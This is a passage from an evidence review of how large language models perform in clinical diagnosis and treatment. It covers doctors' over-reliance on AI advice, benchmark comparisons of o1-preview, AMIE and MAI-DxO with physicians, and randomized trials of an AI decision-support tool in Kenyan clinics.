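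Gains from practice may also have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors. By the final phase they were on average 17 months further into the study and would normally have been improving, although Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

Sánchez classifies evidence of this kind as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or a design that leaves other explanations open. Applying it to chatbots requires a further inference, because spotting a growth on a moving image depends on attention and perception, while choosing a treatment depends on knowledge, judgement and what the patient wants. Doctors who always ask a chatbot for a list of options could plausibly get worse at making one, but this remains conjecture. The Stanford-led trials cannot test it because each doctor took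 part in a single session.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign some doctors to use a chatbot for several months, then have all the doctors answer new cases without it. Ideally, they would test the doctors again after a few more weeks without AI, because a lost habit might return quickly while lost knowledge would probably take longer to rebuild.

### What reduces over-reliance

**Answering before seeing the AI's advice** has the best rationale and modest support. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong advice slightly better when they answered first, but they also ignored much of the good advice. In the skin study, every doctor had to answer first, and some still gave up correct answers for CORA's wrong ones. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell whether the rule prevented more such errors.

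In the workflow trial, GPT-4's synthesis included counter-arguments, but both groups could see them, so the trial does not show whether they helped. A chatbot that anchors on the doctor's answer may also criticize it poorly. A proper test would plant errors in the AI's recommendations and randomly assign doctors to see them with or without counter-arguments.

**Explanations** have worked poorly as a safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased AI had used, and Bihorac reports that this did little to restore their accuracy. The skin study's researchers cite an experiment in which similar highlighting made radiologists quicker to defer to the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also cite research in which non-experts trusted an LLM's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

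Confidence scores could help doctors decide which answers to check, but an LLM's own estimate is a weak basis for them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* evaluated four families of models and found that their stated confidence tended to be too high. Measuring how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly worked better in some analyses. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and a high score on a wrong answer could make a doctor less likely to question it.

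Training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from the planted errors. It may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute tested whether doctors stop following a wrong AI when they see how patients fare. They ran two online experiments with 223 doctors, which the Russian medical news site Medical Insider covered (Хусаинов, 2026, *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*). The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI classified each fictional patient as likely or unlikely to respond well, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the AI's wrong classifications even though the outcomes contradicted them. In one experiment, they did not notice that the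 drug had no effect. Real patients would provide slower and less clear feedback, since many recover or get worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

Most of these measures draw attention to something the AI has written, so they would do less about omissions, the most common severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. An explanation or a confidence score attached to a recommended drug does not show that the plan lacks an urgent referral. Doctors who write their own plan first at least have a list to compare with the AI's. That is a reason to test the plan-first rule on treatment cases where a vital step has been deliberately removed from the AI's advice.

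## Repeating the test with newer models

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since the treatment trial. On the five treatment cases, GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points above doctors with conventional resources, so doctors using it did not have to improve much to match it. Newer models have a far larger lead over unaided doctors. The little evidence on doctors who use these newer models suggests that the doctors improve but still do worse than the models alone.

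### The same five cases, answered by o1-preview

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) repeated the test most directly in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the published version of the *Science* study. They gave o1-preview the treatment trial's cases, using the prompt that the trial's researchers had written for GPT-4.

| Who answered | Median score | Middle half of scores | o1-preview's lead after adjustment (95% CI) |
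|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 79% to 91% | – |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 33% to 52% | 41.0 (28.7 to 53.4) |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% | 31% to 54% | 41.9 (31.8 to 52.0) |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 34% | 23% to 48% | 48.4 (38.3 to 58.5) |

The scores of o1-preview and of doctors with GPT-4 hardly overlap. Three quarters of the model's answers scored at least 79%, while three quarters of the doctors' answers scored 54% or less.

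In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues reported a median score of 86%. They had run each of the five cases only once, so the median was the score of a single answer, the third best. For the journal version, they ran each case three times. The median rose to 89%, and the interval for the lead over GPT-4 narrowed by about a third. They also dropped the word "superhuman" from the title and conclusions.

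Memorization probably does not explain the high score. o1-preview's training text ended in October 2023, a month before the first doctor saw the cases, so it should not have included the adapted cases or the rubrics. It could have included the older podcast episodes on the same subjects.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than in the original trial because Brodeur and colleagues did not recruit doctors to answer these cases again. They reused the scores from the earlier study as a comparison group, known as historical controls. Different graders, Evelyn Bin Ling and Priyank Jain, marked o1-preview's answers, with no doctors' answers mixed in to hide the source.

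More lenient marking would make o1-preview look better than it was. But on the atrial fibrillation case, a generous reading of the rubric would add about two points out of 23 to a weak answer. That is 9 percentage points, too few to produce a gap of 41. Some of the lead could also come from longer lists, which the rubric rewards.

The rerun of the six diagnosis cases was less informative. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors with conventional resources. After adjustment, o1-preview led those doctors by 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The interval for its lead over GPT-4 ran from −19.0 to 27.7. The paper's abstract says that the model outperformed doctors "in all experiments", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The six cases are also of little use for comparing good models with each other, because the scores are already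 close to 100%.

No doctor worked with o1-preview on any of the cases, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, so the rerun does not test whether doctors with AI match the AI alone. It does show that doctors with conventional resources would now have to gain about 48 points to match it, instead of 7.

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1, GPT-4o and two attending doctors on the real records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using the information available by then: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is (triage); at the emergency doctor's first assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attendings scored the lists without being told their source.

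The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two doctors. By admission, it led that doctor by only two patients, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. A correct diagnosis listed fifth counted as much as one listed first.

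The blinding mostly worked. One rater answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists and the other for 83.6%. But the second rater correctly identified the source of another 15.2%, so they were nearly always right when they guessed. The two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so judging whether a diagnosis is "very close" is quite subjective.

The two doctors in the comparison were internists, not the emergency doctors who treated these patients, and they read records without being able to examine anyone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, a collection of comments for journalists, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the press release said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", although the task was to write a list of diagnoses as a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues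 call the test a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs care first, where to send patients and what to do immediately.

Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh thought such systems were starting to look useful as second opinions, especially for widening the range of diseases a doctor considers, but he wanted studies of whether they improve decisions, reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper does not analyse which patients the model gets wrong. At triage the model missed about 25 of the 76. If those were mostly older patients, or people who spoke little English, its average accuracy would be a poor guide to its safety for them.

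A second opinion helps most when it is right about the patients the first doctor gets wrong. The percentages in the table do not show how often o1 was right when a doctor was wrong, and nobody showed o1's list to a doctor to see whether it changed a decision.

### AMIE and treatment over several visits

Google's AMIE has had a more realistic test of treatment decisions than o1-preview, because it had to question the patient and adjust its plan as the illness changed. Liévin and colleagues compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented scenarios, each with three visits. In every scenario, an actor playing the patient chatted by text with both AMIE and a doctor, in random order. After each visit, AMIE and the doctor each wrote a diagnosis and a plan.

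AMIE divides the work between two programs built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. One talks to the patient and keeps a running summary across visits. The other searches a library of clinical guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one plan with references, all within a minute.

The doctors had the same guidelines and could read them for as long as they liked after the chat, but the guidelines were British and the doctors practised in Canada and India. The table shows how often a panel of three specialists gave a favourable rating, with AMIE's figure before the doctors'.

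| Specialists' judgement | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

These results are harder to explain as a reward for long lists than the o1-preview score is, because the specialists could mark a plan down for bad advice. At the third visit, they judged 98% of AMIE's plans free of significant errors, compared with 89% of the doctors' plans. AMIE was no better than the doctors at avoiding inappropriate tests (88% against 90%).

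The test's format probably explains part of the gap in precision. A precise plan names the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days instead of just recommending "an antibiotic". In a real clinic, doctors order drugs through software that often fills in standard doses. Liévin and colleagues expect such software would have improved AMIE's performance, but it would presumably help a doctor who typed a vague plan even more.

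The design favoured AMIE in other ways too. The team built the scenarios around the guidelines in AMIE's library, and gave them definite answers so that specialists could score them reliably. Liévin and colleagues note that experienced doctors depart from guidelines more often than novices do, sometimes for good reasons. The doctors were also not used to seeing patients by text chat. The schedule helped the doctors, though, because visits set weeks or months apart in the scenarios took place a day or two apart, leaving them little time to forget the patient.

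AMIE also did better than the doctors on a separate multiple-choice test of drug knowledge. On the harder questions, with references available to both, AMIE was right 57.9% of the time and the doctors 47.8%. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 scored about as well as AMIE on this test, so such results may not require a specially built system.

Liévin and colleagues did not include a group of doctors working with AMIE. Their study is good evidence that an AI can write plans that specialists prefer under these conditions, but it adds nothing to the treatment trial's evidence on whether AI alone does as well as doctors using AI.

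### MAI-DxO and the tools doctors are allowed

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has the most striking recent scores, but for diagnosis rather than treatment. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study of the system that *Science* published on 22 October. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, software called an orchestrator makes an LLM act as a panel of experts who discuss the case. The panel decides what to ask the patient and what to look for in the examination, then orders tests, reads the results and revises its ideas.

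Having the system ask questions imitates a doctor's work better than giving it the whole case at once. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The patients were still simulated, and the answers came from written cases.

The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors using textbooks and the internet, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was correct 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

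Doctors solved only 22% of the hard cases without any references. News reports that called MAI-DxO 3.7 times as accurate as doctors used that figure, but the ratio falls to 2.3 when the doctors have references. An earlier version of the comparison tested doctors only in the less realistic condition, without their usual tools. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives that version's result as 85.5% for the AI and 20% for the doctors.

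The choice of doctors also matters. They were generalists, but hospitals normally send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, a point that 박 (2026) attributes to TechCrunch in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and on those the doctors did better and the gap was smaller.

MAI-DxO chose tests, which is part of management, and the researchers estimated their cost. A version tuned to save money correctly diagnosed 81% of the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. Reuters reported that the system's tests also cost less than the doctors' tests. In contrast, the *NEJM AI* cost study found that ordinary LLMs ordered far more than doctors did. The two studies used very different patients, but the contrast suggests that over-ordering depends partly on how developers set up a system. Neither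 the scores nor the costs show whether MAI-DxO would choose the right treatment once it had the diagnosis.

### The argument that doctors still weigh treatment options better

In *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, Andrew Parsons (2026) accepts that AI now rivals or beats doctors at diagnosis but argues that doctors remain better at weighing treatment options. Parsons is a doctor at the University of Virginia who studies management reasoning. The article appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and A2 Independent reprinted it in full.

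Parsons is not surprised that AI diagnoses well. Doctors match patients against their illness scripts, and an LLM similarly learns which symptoms and diseases tend to appear together in text. He argues that treatment is different because someone has to decide which of several reasonable options is best for a particular patient.

Parsons illustrates this with two invented men, Marcus and Tomás, who are both 68 and have the same slow-growing cancer, confined to the prostate. They can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. He cites a study that followed men with early prostate cancer for 15 years. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of it, whether treated or monitored, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in the monitored men.

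Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, a more immediate threat than the cancer, and he has watched a friend come out of radiation diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons argues that an AI could give both men the statistics but has no information about what they have been through or which risks they would accept. Guidelines and risk scores describe an average patient who doesn't exist. A good doctor can also revisit the uncertainty with the patient as circumstances change.

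The article cites no comparison between doctors and AI on treatment. It uses the *Science* study as evidence that o1 is good at diagnosis, but does not mention that in the same study o1-preview scored 89% on treatment, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources. Specialists also rated AMIE's plans higher than doctors' plans over three visits. The available tests therefore go against the headline claim that doctors are better at weighing options.

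But those tests only partly cover what Parsons is describing. On the atrial fibrillation case, the patient's preferences are worth two points out of 23, so an answer could have the failing he has in mind, ignoring those preferences completely, and still score 91%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, also points to the benchmark SCT-Bench, which tests judgments about how a new piece of information should change a doctor's view of a diagnosis or treatment. According to its supplement, systems with near-perfect scores on medical knowledge may still do poorly on that benchmark.

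The AMIE study addresses his concern more directly, because the AI had to ask questions to learn about the patient's situation. Specialists and actors rated how well AMIE and the doctors handled tasks such as monitoring the plan and building a relationship. About half of these comparisons were ties, but AMIE won far more of the rest than the doctors did. Still, three text chats with an actor are very different from the years Tomás's doctor has spent treating his heart failure.

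But many patients do not have a doctor who knows them well. Liévin and colleagues observe that people often see a different clinician at each visit, and suggest that an AI that remembers earlier visits could provide some continuity. Parsons compares a doctor who knows the patient well with an AI that has been told nothing. Much of the doctor's advantage in his example comes from information, most of which a patient or doctor could type into a chatbot in a few sentences.

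A fairer test would be to give a doctor and an AI the same notes on Marcus and Tomás, including the heart failure and the friend, and see whether each recommends different care for the two men. If the AI did as well as the doctor, Parsons would still have a good argument for having someone who can find out what a patient fears and help him live with the choice, but not for the claim that doctors weigh the options better.

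### Doctors working with newer models

Few studies have tested doctors using a newer model for treatment decisions. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight comparisons of doctors and AI. Three of them include doctors using the AI, and only one of those, the original GPT-4 trial, is about treatment.

Trials that did test all three arrangements give a rough idea of what to expect. The last column below shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the higher-scoring AI closed when doctors could use the AI.

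| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis trial | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | about an eighth |
| Lists of ten diagnoses for published cases | Google's AMIE, early version | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | about half |
| Diagnosis by trained doctors in Pakistan | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 70% |
| Treatment trial | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | about 90% |

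(The shares use adjusted differences where the researchers reported them, and all are uncertain.)

The o1-preview model scored 48.4 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors using the model would have to gain almost all of that lead to match it. If they gained the same share of the lead as doctors did in the treatment trial, they would finish about 5 points behind the model. They would finish 14 points behind with the share seen in Pakistan and 42 points behind with the share from the diagnosis trial. These figures are only illustrations, because the tasks differ and doctors might rely more on a model that is obviously better.

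A trial like this would also help explain why doctors using GPT-4 scored about the same (41%) as GPT-4 alone (42%). Xing suggested to the Science Media Centre that doctors "may unconsciously defer" to the AI. The doctors interviewed about GPT-4 tended to dislike its treatment advice, which is some evidence against this. We can't tell from the scores, because GPT-4 was so close to the doctors' own level that they would have scored about the same whether they copied its answers or only took a few reminders from it. With o1-preview, doctors who copied its answers would score nearly 90%, while doctors who gained the same 6.5 points as before would score in the low 40s.

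The closest thing to a repeat of the trial with a newer model is the randomized part of the NOHARM study. Access to GPT-5.4 raised doctors' scores on treatment plans, but they scored below many AI systems working alone. AI access therefore still helps doctors, but it apparently no longer brings them level with AI alone.

The researchers calculated that those doctors' own plans, combined with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, would have outscored GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. The doctors' plans must therefore have included appropriate steps that GPT-5.4's answers lacked.

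## Moving from written cases to real patients

Doctors in the treatment trial read a written case about the woman with atrial fibrillation and never met her. A nurse had already noticed the irregular rhythm, someone had asked whether she felt it, and the case writers had chosen which facts to include. The doctors only had to decide what to do.

### What a vignette leaves out

In *AI medical chatbots*, a column in *The BMJ*, family doctor Salisbury (2026) points out that patients don't mention every relevant symptom at the start and add distracting details because they don't know what matters. Many have symptoms that fit several diseases or none, and the doctor has to judge when it is safe to leave a symptom unexplained.

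Doctors working from a written case also don't examine the patient. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose at a clinic in Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold. An AI tool that checks her notes suggested listening to his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whooshing sound. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The tool was useful only because someone had measured his heart rate and Njeri could use a stethoscope. A written case would probably have stated both the high heart rate and the whooshing sound.

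Doctors in the treatment trial averaged 11 to 13 minutes per case, about as long as a visit at Njeri's clinics, but they could spend all that time reading, thinking and typing. They could not ask the woman what she wanted, and they never found out whether she later had a stroke or a serious bleed.

Test cases also differ from the patients doctors see on a normal day. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that researchers screen the cases beforehand and often score all errors equally. In practice, missing an emergency is much worse than sending a healthy person for a check-up.

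### Randomizing visits, clinicians or clinics

To find out whether AI improves real care, researchers have to give it to some clinicians or patients and withhold it from others. If they randomize visits, the same clinician sees patients with and without AI at the same clinic, so the two sets of visits are very similar. But clinicians learn from the AI, which shrinks the measured benefit. For example, a clinician warned about a missing test on Monday may order that test unprompted on Tuesday, when the AI is off.

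Randomizing whole clinics avoids this and stops colleagues from passing tips to the other group. But a network of 16 clinics has only eight in each group, so one unusual clinic can distort the result. Randomizing individual clinicians is a compromise, because each clinician stays in one group but can still talk to colleagues in the other.

It also costs some precision. One clinician's patients tend to get similar care, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. Researchers allow for this with a multiplier called the design effect:

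design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike one clinician's patients are and is usually between 0 and 1. In a randomized trial in Kenya, the researchers planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. Even with a correlation that small, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 unrelated ones.

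### Choosing what to count

McKinney and colleagues point out that researchers also have to choose between outcomes that are easy to trace to the AI and outcomes that matter most to patients. A rating of the treatment plan is easy to trace, because the plan follows directly from the advice. Death matters far more, but it has many other causes and is rare in primary care.

Rare outcomes require very large trials. The Kenyan researchers planned for 9,000 patients so they could detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than four times as many.

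Trials in hospitals can need fewer patients because bad outcomes are more common there. If 20% of patients in intensive care died, a trial of about 1,800 patients with independent outcomes could detect a fall to 15%. A registry entry from the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, describes a randomized trial of ChatGPT-5 in intensive care, but no results appear to be available yet.

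### Fewer recorded errors in Nairobi

One large study of an LLM in live care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that clinicians must acknowledge, though they still make every decision.

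Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, though the two groups' visits add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% CI) |
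|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The researchers calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

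Patients did not clearly feel better as a result. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Most patients in both groups recovered within days despite the many errors, so fixing an error would often have made no difference to what they reported by phone.

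The ratings have weaknesses too. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than by chance (kappa 0.22). The raters also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did, especially for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. But the raters also found fewer inappropriate drugs, which longer notes alone would not explain.

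Return visits can also be misleading. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). If an AI tool stops a clinician from prescribing a needless antibiotic, the patient may look for one at another clinic, and a study that counts such visits would record this as a failure.

Giving clinicians the tool was not enough to change their practice. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed staff how often they left red warnings unresolved. By the end, clinicians using the tool left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits. In the other group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings, the rate would have been about 40%. The median visit took 16.4 minutes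 with AI Consult, compared with 13.0 in the other group. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

### The randomized trial that followed

A more independent trial of the same tool started four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

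The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The interval includes both a substantial benefit and a slight harm, so we can't conclude from the trial that AI Consult helped patients or that it made no difference.

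NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds, and the raw count of failures was slightly higher with AI. The two results can differ in this way because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where more of the clinicians had AI, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

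The panel also rated 2,000 visits and judged care better with AI. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (95% CI 1.25 to 2.34), and the result for diagnosis was similar. But the trial found no clear differences in several specific decisions, including the use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit:

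- Clinicians often did not follow good advice. The panel considered 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and 57% partly. Penda did not add incentives to use the tool, as it had in the earlier study.
- Some clinicians in the new control group had probably used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks in the earlier study. By its end, clinicians with the tool were triggering fewer red warnings in the first place, so they may have kept some of what they learned.
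- Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, which leaves less to improve than at many other clinics.

The trial is reassuring about common harms but not rare ones. Reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the tool, but they judged about 4% of the red-alert responses unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* summarizes an earlier study of 16 Kenyan clinics, in which clinicians at least partly adopted 59% of an LLM's harmful recommendations, though follow-up found no injured patients.

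Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team decided not to extend the trial. Running the tool cost about 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having, but a trial large enough to prove that benefit would cost far more than the tool itself.

### Judging the plan with the patient in the room

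A study at two clinics in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, gives a reason to be cautious about ratings based on notes. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an LLM's feedback. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient and compared the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. Because both plans were for the same patient, differences between patients could not affect the result.

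The health workers liked the LLM's advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The revised plans impressed academic doctors who read the notes, but not the doctors who had met the patients. The effect on laboratory testing was also mixed. With the LLM, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative, and they did not detect significantly more cases.

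Some of the researchers behind the Stanford-led trials have also studied AI with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of Google's AMIE at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it. The doctor or nurse practitioner seeing the patient received a transcript before the appointment.

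The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. The patients were not a random sample of the clinic's visitors, because staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health problems, pregnant patients and people who could not use a computer. Even after this screening, two patients had to leave the study because the complaint in their chart was not the one they wanted to discuss, which does not happen with a written case.

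AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the first diagnosis on the list was right in 56%. These figures may be a little high because no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases analysed, so it often rested on the judgement of a clinician who had access to AMIE's list.

AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which neither patients nor clinicians saw. Three doctors rated each one alongside the clinic's own plan. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinic's plans as more practical and cost-effective. In the earlier study with actors, specialists had clearly preferred AMIE's plans. The two studies used different systems, doctors and cases, but the contrast is consistent with clinicians benefiting from examining patients and knowing how their own clinic works. The clinic study had no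 comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it cannot show whether the conversation improved anyone's health.

None of these four studies showed that AI made patients healthier, and only the two in Kenya compared patients' outcomes with and without it.

| Study | Quality of decisions | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First AI Consult study, Kenya | Fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment | No significant difference |
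| Randomized AI Consult trial, Kenya | Better-rated diagnoses and plans | No significant difference |
| LLM feedback, Nigeria | Better on paper, little or no improvement to doctors who saw the patients | No comparison reported |
| AMIE, Boston | Similar to clinicians, but less practical and cost-effective | No comparison group |

### What doctors ask AI now

Doctors are already using AI without this evidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, of how 950,000 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians submitted 270 million queries over that period.

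Of the queries, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and only 13.9% were about diagnosis. Most trials comparing doctors with and without an LLM have tested diagnosis, so there is less evidence about the treatment and management decisions that doctors ask about more often. The treatment trial's question is more relevant to everyday practice now than it was in 2023, when its doctors used GPT-4.

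Clinicians also often asked about treatments outside their own specialty, where they probably have the most to gain but are less able to notice a bad answer. The study covers one product and counts questions rather than decisions, so it does not show how often an answer changed a patient's care. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said little is known about how AI use is affecting patients.

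### Patients who go straight to a chatbot

About one in six American adults uses a chatbot for health information, without a doctor, at least once a month, according to surveys cited by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Their trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK.

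Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient at home, named possible conditions and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

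| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% CI 1.45 to 2.13).

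The transcripts show two problems. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they received the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important information in their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. Second, people failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were barely more accurate.

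Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Salisbury objects to the researchers' question about why humans "fail" when using these tools, because sorting out an incomplete story is part of a doctor's job. That is a fair criticism of a chatbot that answers before asking enough questions. But she also presents the low rate of correct actions, 43%, as a measure of the chatbots' advice, when it was the overall rate for the participants' own choices. Participants without a chatbot also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

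The participants were not ill. Real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully or take the advice more seriously, but they might also be frightened or confused, and they would not have a doctor's written summary to consult. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users scored higher than real people and that the two sets of scores were only weakly related, so newer models that do better with simulated patients might not do better with real ones.

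The Boston study suggests that some of the problem comes from how developers design the conversation. AMIE asked for missing details, summarized what the patient had told it and invited corrections before it suggested a diagnosis. A patient using an ordinary chatbot could ask it to do the same. The Boston patients were a selected group and a doctor was watching, so the 90% is not comparable with the Oxford figures.

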